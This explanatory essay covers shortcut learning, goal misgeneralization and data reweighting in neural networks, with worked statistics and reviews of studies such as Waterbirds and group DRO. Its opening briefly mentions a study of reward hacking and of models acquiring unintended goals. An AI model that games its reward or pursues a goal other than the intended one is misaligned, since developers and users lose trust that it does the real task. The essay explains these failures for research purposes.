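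Language models can make the same mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every label was right, but the model learned to choose answers by position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment to explain how an AI model can acquire goals its developers did not intend.

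### A failure of identification

Statisticians would call this a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if knowing the whole population the data came from would be enough to determine it. Unlike sampling error, this failure does not shrink as the sample grows.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person remains infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 5 fits as well as β = 0.15 with D = 20. But at the peak, about 6% of the population would be infectious at once if D is 5, and 30% if D is 20. Even a perfect count of early cases could not distinguish between these possibilities, though a separate study of how long patients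 stay infectious could.

In CoinRun, likewise, a million more levels with the coin at the end would fit both goals, getting the coin and reaching the end, as well as the first thousand did. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if two goals are indistinguishable in the training environment, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

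Many real datasets contain some evidence that distinguishes between the rules. In the earlier example, where background and animal match in 99.9% of images, the few images where they conflict favor the shape rule. Sample size can then matter because it changes how strongly those images count against a simpler rule.

### Equal loss, different computation

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that models that perform equally well on the training data can compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore generalize differently. In their view, developers mostly control a model's behavior by choosing its training data, without understanding how the data shape its internal computation. If so, standard tests do not provide enough assurance for widely used, highly capable systems.

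They support this with a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. It concerns Bayesian inference, which gives each parameter setting a probability based on a prior and on how well it fits the data. Smaller terms aside, Bayesian inference favors a simple solution over a more accurate, complex one as long as

n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ,

where n is the number of examples, Δλ is the difference in complexity and Δℓ is the difference in average loss.

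In the photographs with a 99.9% match, a model that relied on background and had well-calibrated confidence would have an average loss of about 0.008, while a perfect shape rule would have a loss close to zero. If the shape rule were more complex by 10 units (a figure chosen only for illustration), the background rule would win until the sample reached about 1,250 photographs. If the match were perfect, the difference in loss (Δℓ) would be zero and the simpler rule would win at every sample size.

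Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the formula is at most a guide to what networks do. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which training moved from a simpler to a more complex solution, much as the theory would suggest, but the simpler solution generalized while the more complex one had memorized examples. A bias toward simplicity can help or harm, depending on whether the intended rule is the simpler one.

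Yang and Park's experiments provide more direct evidence that internal differences matter. Supplying the cities' true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. They also tried to improve poor models by training them to copy a good one. Training on the good model's outputs left accuracy at about 7%, although the poor models' outputs already matched on most of the text and came to match slightly more. Training the poor models to match its internal activations raised accuracy to about 28%. Yang and Park could not find a measurement that reliably identifies good models in advance, and most of their evidence comes from this artificial world.

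Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked well so far and may continue to do so. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed pressures and temperatures to extremes. The disagreement is largely about how far future use will depart from the conditions developers can test. Near those conditions, a good test is a sound basis for trusting a model, whatever it computes internally. Another objection is that the necessary understanding may be unattainable, which they concede is plausible.

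### How often runs agree

Changing the random seed does not usually make a large difference. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Among models of the same size, accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent, and internal representations of grammar and meaning developed in similar ways. Only two runs were outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in their loss during training.

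The models agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues found values of about 0.5 for Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, that would mean that two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy also varied across seeds, from 21% to 32% for models with 160 million parameters, a size at which PolyPythias had found no outliers, and from 30% to 54% for models with 410 million.

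Scale may reduce the disagreement. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how closely models trained from different seeds agree when predicting the next word. Larger models grew more alike late in training, but the smallest never did. Models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. For some abilities, however, a run either succeeds or fails. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups when tested on numbers of a different length from those in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar split on many language tasks, with larger models more likely to succeed. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters, and few researchers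 can afford to repeat the pretraining of much larger ones.

The composition of the data can also determine whether training runs learn the same rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained models to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "The dog that doesn't bark does sleep" is "Does the dog that doesn't bark sleep?", which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. A model that moved the first auxiliary instead would begin the question with "Doesn't". All the training questions fit both rules, and all the models scored 100% on test questions of the same kind.

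When trained on the questions alone, none of the models from 50 random seeds learned the English rule. When the training data also included statements to copy, and these had a clause in the middle, as the dog sentence does, most models learned the English rule, even though no training question distinguished the two rules. When about 10% of the added statements had a simpler structure, some of the runs that settled on a rule scored 0% on the conflict cases and others scored 100%. The mix of training data affected how likely models were to learn each rule, but the seed determined the outcome of each run.

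Behavior that the training objective leaves open can still follow a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. Each agent then chose between pairs of objects, including some with colors and shapes it had never seen. The training reward had not constrained these choices, but in about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. When the two goals shared a color or shape, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably, even though the two tasks were the same.

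## Which cue does a network rely on when several predict the label?

A photograph of a cow contains the animal's outline, the pattern of its coat and the grass around it, and each of these predicts the label. Networks choose among such cues in a fairly regular way, which researchers can now partly forecast. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace many failures of AI systems to one problem. A network learns an unintended rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions, such as real use. They call this shortcut learning. (In their usage the rule itself is the shortcut, while here the word means the cue behind it.)

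"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules by which tests they pass, using pictures of stars and moons as an example. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The rule "star if any pixel is white" fails on these pictures. A rule that memorizes the training pictures passes there but fails on new pictures from the same source. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels pass both tests, because each of these features separates the stars from the smaller moons. Only the shape rule still works when the objects move and change size.

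A plain three-layer network learned the position rule. A convolutional network could not have learned it, because such a network scans the whole picture with the same small filters. The architecture can therefore exclude a rule that the data allow. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that data alone rarely constrain a model enough. They add that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by several orders of magnitude.

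### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues combined a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. A standard ResNet-50 labeled the picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, whereas people mostly go by shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard models classify 70–80% of such pictures by texture. Researchers call this preference texture bias.

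Texture predicts the label well in ordinary photographs, so training on a representative sample of them doesn't discourage a network from using it. But when Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet that a program had repainted in unrelated styles, the network learned to rely on shape instead.

Later work disputes how strong the original bias is. The usual score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

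shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture).

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8 shape answers and 2 texture answers gets the same score as one with 80 and 20. They also found that many of the test pictures are hard to recognize. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape's category for 4% of the standard test pictures and the texture's for 21%, so most answers matched neither. On a new set with clearer cues, the figures were 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

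*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suppressed shape, texture or color in images and measured how much accuracy fell, instead of using pictures with conflicting cues. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear, and newer architectures and training methods reduced that reliance. Models for medical images relied more on color and models for satellite images more on texture, so the training data affect which cue a model relies on.

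It is hard to tell from photographs alone why networks have these preferences. The preferred cue may predict the label more reliably than the others, or it may only be easier to detect.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data in which they could set a cue's predictivity and availability separately. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

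Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden values, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, on which the intended rule depends. The researchers drew each value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The larger μ is, the more often the value's sign matches the label. They set the core feature's predictivity to 0.9, which requires μ_c = 1.282, while a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 requires μ_s = 1.036. Within each class, the two values had a correlation of 0.6.

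The network receives 100 numbers that mix the two values:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The ratio α_s/α_c sets the shortcut's relative availability. At a ratio of 64, a change in the shortcut moves the input 64 times as far as an equal change in the core feature. But a network could undo the scaling and recover both values exactly, so the ratio does not affect how much the input reveals about the label.

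Because the shortcut carries some information, even an ideal model would use it a little. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. When the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. It is right 90.7% of the time, barely better than the 90% that the core feature achieves alone.

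To measure a network's reliance on the shortcut, the researchers had it classify 900 points spread evenly over the possible values of z_s and z_c. Reliance is 1 if the answers depend only on the shortcut, −1 if they depend only on the core feature, and 0 if they depend equally on both. Then

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

When both features were equally predictive, with a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the more available one. They preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, if its advantage in availability was large enough.

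Poor sampling cannot explain this result. The 3,200 training examples were drawn at random from the same population that defines the optimal classifier, with equal numbers from each class. In a sample of that size, a predictivity of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so chance would almost never make the shortcut more predictive than the core feature in the sample. The training set also contained many counterexamples to the shortcut, which indicated the wrong class about 480 times, compared with about 320 times for the core feature.

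The bias depended on the architecture. Deeper networks were more biased than shallower ones trained on the same data. Linear networks, whose layers only scale and add their inputs, had little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, was enough to produce a clear bias.

Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. A linear network is equally sensitive to changes in either feature's availability, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product α × μ. In the example above, the shortcut has the larger product once its availability is more than 1.282/1.036, or about 1.24, times the core feature's. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, and its proof relies on several approximations, including tightly clustered data.

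Similar effects appeared in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on images of a circle and a square whose colors encoded the two values. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied on the circle too much, even when it was less predictive than the square. This may help explain why networks so commonly use backgrounds as shortcuts, since the background often fills more of a photograph than the animal does. In composite images of birds on land or water, enlarging the bird raised accuracy on conflict cases.

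The size of a cue may also explain some texture bias. In the standard test pictures, the misleading texture covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing that texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary models about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

### How much data it takes to overcome a shortcut

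Hermann and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed, so their runs do not show whether more data would have helped. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a formula for the effect of adding data, which resembles the one from singular learning theory. The paper explains simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions rather than complex ones, by treating learning as data compression.

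Suppose you want to send a colleague the labels for N pictures that the colleague already has. You could first send a rule that predicts the labels, and then use a code that corrects the rule where necessary. A label to which the rule gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so an accurate rule makes the labels cheap to send. Leaving out the cost of randomness that no rule could predict, the total is

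total = L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the average number of excess bits per label. The theory assumes that training selects the rule with the lowest total.

Now compare a shortcut rule (L_s, D_s) with a core rule (L_c, D_c) that is more complex but more accurate. The totals are equal when L_s + N D_s = L_c + N D_c, which gives the crossover sample size:

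N* = (L_c − L_s) / (D_s − D_c).

If the core rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per example, N* is 2,000/0.05, or 40,000 examples. The shortcut rule has the lower total until the training set reaches that size, after which the core rule does.

The saving depends on how often the shortcut fails. If the core rule is always right and the shortcut rule's confidence is well calibrated, the saving is 0.05 bits when the shortcut fails in 0.56% of cases. In the table below, the complexity gap stays at 2,000 bits, an illustrative figure, while the share of conflict cases varies.

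| Conflict cases in the data | Bits saved per example | Crossover sample size | Conflict cases in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never reached | None |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | About 175,000 | About 175 |
| 0.56% | 0.05 | 40,000 | About 224 |
| 5% | 0.286 | About 7,000 | About 350 |
| 25% | 0.811 | About 2,500 | About 620 |

A representative sample has the same share of conflict cases as the population, so a developer can reach the crossover only by collecting more examples. Deliberately adding conflict cases would lower the crossover. The first row corresponds to the original CoinRun levels.

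Marty and colleagues tested the account on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colors. The network had to tell whether a digit was less than 5. In one experiment, the digit always determined the label, while the color matched the label in 75% of the pictures. Networks trained on few pictures relied on color, and those trained on more relied on the shape of the digit. The switch occurred near the predicted sample size, but it was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

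### When more data makes a model less robust

The same formula implies that more data can do harm by shifting the advantage from the intended rule to a competing one. This happens when the intended rule is simpler than its competitor but less accurate on the training population.

A second experiment with the digits created this situation. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a rule based on the digit's shape could be right at most 85% of the time. They also split the pictures between two sources and gave the colors opposite meanings in each, so color alone could not predict the label. A strip of pixels at the edge of each picture identified its source, but the strip had 50 random patterns for each source. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could combine source and color to predict every label, including the flipped ones.

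The shape rule needs 0.61 excess bits per example here, while the pattern rule needs none. If memorizing the patterns took 10,000 more bits than learning the shapes (again illustrative), the pattern rule would need fewer bits in total beyond about 16,400 examples. In the experiment, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sample sizes and then fell as the networks began to use the patterns. The pattern rule can't work on pictures from a new source with unfamiliar patterns, so a larger random sample made the networks more accurate on the population it came from and less reliable elsewhere.

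Marty and colleagues repeated the experiments with more or less reliable cues and with different numbers of patterns. The correlation between the predicted and observed crossover points was 0.976, which strongly supports the theory, but the predictions require a lot of information. To estimate a rule's complexity, the researchers trained the same kind of network on data in which only one cue was informative and measured how quickly it learned. "Simple" therefore means quick for this network to learn, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call available. The method also requires researchers to know the competing cues in advance and to train many networks from scratch. To limit the computation, Marty and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers.

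### How gradient descent comes to favor the shortcut

The compression account predicts which rule training will select without describing the steps that lead there. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow those steps in a mathematical proof. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method with small random batches.)

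Each input in the problem is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal, a function known as XOR. Neither value alone gives any information about the label. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. Each batch is a fresh random sample from the population, so the network is not limited to one fixed sample that might happen to be misleading.

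Early in training, the parts of the network that respond to the shortcut and to XOR both grow by a roughly constant percentage per step, but the initial gradient toward the shortcut is about √d times larger. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently using the shortcut alone. Those examples then have almost no loss left, so they contribute little to learning XOR.

As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on conflict cases. This holds even after the network has seen as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

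The proof requires conflict cases to become ever rarer as d grows. When their share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that the network can learn XOR later in training if the share is large enough. It does so with a separate group of units, and the shortcut remains in the others. In their simplified model of a single unit, the XOR part grows at a rate of

2λ(1−λ) × ln((1−λ)/λ).

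The rate is 0.40 with 10% conflict cases, 0.09 with 1%, and 0.014 with 0.1%. Learning the intended rule would therefore take roughly 30 times as long with 0.1% as with 10%, so in practice training could stop before the network learns it.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives another explanation of why networks learn shortcuts early. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical description of training that is exact for infinitely wide networks. In this description, the network's output is a sum of fixed patterns called eigenfunctions, and each pattern's eigenvalue κ sets how fast the network learns it. After training time t, the error remaining in a pattern is e^(−ηκt) of its original size, where η is the step size. If one pattern has κ = 10 and another has κ = 1, the network has learned only 37% of the second by the time it has learned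 99% of the first.

Lim and colleagues show that in a linear network, the fast patterns are those that pick out large clusters of similar examples. When most cows stand on grass, cow-on-grass pictures form such a cluster. The large clusters also keep their influence after training. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions and are equally spread out, the weight on each direction is

w = πm / (σ² + πm²),

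where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its center from zero, and σ² is the variance within clusters. Take two clusters with shares of 95% and 5%, both with m = 1. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05. If σ² is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83. In this model, the proportions in the data directly affect the learned rule, and the effect is large when examples within a cluster vary a lot.

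This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding of little shortcut bias in linear networks, because they measured bias relative to the optimal classifier, and the weights that Lim and colleagues derive are already the best linear fit to the whole population. A linear network can therefore rely heavily on a shortcut without any error in sampling or training. A nonlinear network can add a further bias toward whichever cue is easiest to extract.

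Lim and colleagues also examined a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and faces. The shortcut labels matched the network's fast patterns better than the true labels did. But the researchers had identified those shortcut labels from the network's predictions, so this check supports the explanation without showing that the method can find a shortcut beforehand.

### Larger and newer models

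The proofs cover two-layer or linear networks, and the crossover experiments used small networks. Nobody has calculated a crossover sample size for a large language model, and Marty and colleagues' method would require training one from scratch many times. Pretraining also complicates the calculation because it may already have taught the model most of a complex rule, in which case fine-tuning would need fewer examples to bring that rule out. Hermann and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet helped, but the pretrained ResNet-50 was still sensitive to changes in the background.

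The general pattern extends to several modern image models. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied four architectures, including a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They trained networks on clean and altered pictures side by side, with some layers in common, to find which layers were responsible for a shortcut. They found that no single group of layers was responsible. Early layers mostly picked up the unwanted cue, while later layers mostly lost the useful ones. The details differed so much between datasets and architectures that they doubt a general layer-by-layer remedy exists.

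How a model is trained can also change which cue it prefers. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image models still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that language guidance during training shifts them toward shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares models trained on the same image collections with and without a schedule that imitates the development of human eyesight. The models trained with the schedule relied more on shape.

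Models that combine vision and language can have access to both shape and texture cues. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that such models tend to rely on shape, but that changing the written prompt could shift them toward texture with little effect on accuracy. The training data therefore do not determine a single preference for every use of these models.

Language models can rely on sentence structure instead of meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open OLMo-2 language models on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's genre, always came in its own grammatical pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts in the usual pattern. It still completed 93% when antonyms replaced key words and changed the sentence's meaning. When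 the researchers put the facts into a pattern from another subject area, accuracy fell to 40%.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, dropped from 93% to 42% in the same test, so scale did not remove the problem. Neither did instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. However, the test was severe because the fine-tuning data contained no conflict cases. Shaib and colleagues also found weaker evidence of the same shortcut in the larger models GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick. On one task, when the pattern was unfamiliar, Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy fell from 67% to 22% with antonyms but did not change with synonyms.

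Errors from such associations can be hard to notice. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes language models that learned false associations from their training text and then gave wrong answers confidently and consistently. Detection methods based on hesitation or inconsistency missed these errors, and larger models made them too.

Two shortcuts with the same statistics can have different effects. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned through reward when to search the web and when to run Python. In factual training questions, where searching is useful, the researchers planted a marker that alluded to a web index. When the same marker appeared in grade-school math problems, unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 points. The researchers also planted code-related markers in the math training questions, with the same imbalance between groups. These markers changed Python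 use by less than one point on one set of factual questions and by at most 3.8 points on another.

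## Does rebalancing or reweighting the data correct the learned rule?

Survey statisticians often reweight a skewed sample, as in the earlier example of the even split of cow photographs. Suppose the city of 10,000 adults has 9,000 residents under 65, of whom 33% cycle to work, and 1,000 older residents, of whom 3% do. The overall share is still 30%. The council also wants a figure for the older group, but a random sample of 400 would include only about 40 of them, so the council draws 200 people from each group. Statisticians call the groups strata, and they call deliberately over-representing a small stratum oversampling.

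If 66 of the younger people and 6 of the older ones cycle, the raw share is 72/400, or 18%. The council corrects this by weighting each person by the inverse of their inclusion probability, the chance of being drawn. That chance was 1 in 45 for younger residents and 1 in 5 for older ones, so each younger person in the sample represents 45 residents and each older person represents 5. The corrected estimate is (66 × 45 + 6 × 5)/10,000, or 30%. Compared with a simple random sample of 400, this design more than halves the standard error for older residents but raises the citywide standard error from about 2.3 points to 3.

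Post-stratification applies weights after the replies arrive. Suppose a random sample yields 160 replies from younger people, 53 of whom cycle, and 40 from older people, one of whom cycles. The unweighted share of cyclists is 27%. Older people make up 20% of the replies but 10% of the city, so each of their replies gets a weight of 0.5 and each younger person's reply gets a weight of 1.125. The weighted estimate is again 30%.

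Weighting by age works only if the people who reply resemble others of the same age. It would not have fixed the earlier survey, in which cyclists replied more often because they liked the topic.

### Why weights can lose their effect in training

Developers can reweight training data by multiplying each example's loss by a weight, or by drawing some examples more often. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) gives the weight for group g as γ_g/α_g, where γ_g is the group's share of the target population and α_g is its share of the training data. If conflict cases make up 5% of the cow and camel pictures but half of the target population, each conflict case gets a weight of 10 and every other picture gets about 0.53.

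Such weights correct the estimated error rate of a finished model. During training, they matter only if reducing the error on some examples increases it on others. A straight line fitted to curved data must miss some points, and the weights influence which ones. But a large network can fit every example. If it learns the grass rule and memorizes the exceptions, it labels all the training pictures correctly, so its loss can be close to zero whatever the weights are.

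The usual loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights might still matter. For an example that the network already labels correctly, the weighted loss is roughly

w × e^(−cm) = e^(−c(m − ln(w)/c)),

where w is the weight, m is the example's distance from the boundary between the classes, and c is the overall scale of the network's outputs. A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(256)/c, or about 5.5/c. Training keeps increasing c, because larger outputs reduce the loss a little further. At c = 10 the shift is 0.55, and at c = 100 it is 0.055. In linear networks with separable classes, the boundary eventually settles where it would have been without weights.

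Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained deep networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labeled as dogs. After enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The effect also faded in BERT, but with extreme weights this took over 100 passes, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why the effect fades.

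L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameter values, restored some of the weights' influence, presumably because it keeps c from growing. Their influence then depends on the strength of the penalty, which Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose. Deleting part of one class had a more lasting effect. The network labeled more test pictures as the other class, and weighting the examples did not undo this.

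The experiment weighted whole classes, and a model can learn to distinguish cats from dogs without weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a shortcut competes with the intended rule.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this question by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, but it can use the background as a shortcut, which gives the right answer for 95% of each type in the training set of 4,795 pictures.

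| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these pictures labeled all of them correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up only 1.2% of the data. (The test set has each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, and the researchers weighted the results back to the training proportions to get the average.)

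Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to minimize the loss of whichever group currently had the highest loss, instead of the average:

minimize over θ: max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. This method, called group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9%. It made almost no difference on two other datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network must recognize blond hair and can use gender as a shortcut. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral toward another, and words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. The networks fitted nearly every training example in every group, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero.

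This changed when an L2 penalty 10,000 times the usual size kept the networks from fitting every picture in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with ordinary training. The penalty made some errors unavoidable, and ordinary training put them in the small groups, where they added least to the average loss.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

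Simple weighting, which drew equally from each group, also worked on Waterbirds with tuned regularization and early stopping. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Discarding most of the data

A cruder remedy is to cut every group to the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 pictures, less than 5% of the original set. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared this with other methods on the same three datasets and on CivilComments. In CivilComments, a model must detect toxic comments and can use mentions of identity groups as a shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

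| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Drawing equally from each group | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Cutting groups to equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, training on 224 pictures gave a better worst-group result than training on all 4,795. The smaller set is much less representative of a population in which 95% of birds appear on their usual background, but it removes the correlation that made the background useful for classifying the birds.

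Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. With that much tuning, ordinary training did far better than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues first measured, and cutting every group to the same size gained only 3.6 points on Waterbirds. The comparison also supports Byrd and Lipton's finding about weights. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy across the datasets fell by 12 points for drawing equally from each group but by only 1.5 points for cutting every group to the same size.

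Group DRO was clearly better on MultiNLI. Only about 7% of the dataset's sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network still has to learn other cues to do well on the rest. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest would leave about 9,000 of 206,000 pairs, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing that much data cancels the benefit of removing a mild shortcut.

### Features that a network learns but does not use

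A network that fails on waterbirds in a forest may never have learned to recognize a waterbird, or it may recognize the bird but give more weight to the trees. To distinguish these possibilities, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no conflict cases. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, it rose to 94%, close to that of a network trained on balanced data. The network had the information it needed to recognize the birds, but it gave more weight to the background.

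One possible repair is to retrain only the classifier's final layer, which takes little computation. This layer adds up the features from the earlier layers, each multiplied by a weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from each group.

The two-parameter model of cows and camels shows why refitting on balanced data can correct the learned rule. One training run produced the output 0.7b + 0.3s, where b is the background and s is the shape, and the model classified a cow on sand as a camel. In a balanced set, b matches the label only half the time, while s always matches it. Refitting the two weights on this set gives 0 for b and 1 for s, and the model then classifies the cow correctly. If the earlier layers had not extracted s, no choice of weights would have helped.

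The new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points.

The networks for these four datasets had all been pretrained, so some of the useful features may have come from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The label depended on the object, but the digit usually or always matched the label. Some of these networks scored 0% on images where the digit and object conflicted, yet a new classifier could identify the object from their internal features. This failed only when the digit always matched the label and the object was a photograph of a car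 or truck, because the network had not learned the harder feature well enough.

Retraining the last layer was also less effective against texture bias. Retraining it on repainted ImageNet pictures raised the share of shape answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.

Retraining a network's last layer sometimes helped even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training set, which had puzzled researchers. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both datasets, from minority groups 5% the size of the majority groups up to equal sizes. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the balance of the small retraining set predicted worst-group accuracy well, even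 though the earlier layers had learned from data with a different balance. Accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a network trained entirely on data with the same balance as the retraining set.

### Balancing requires knowing the groups

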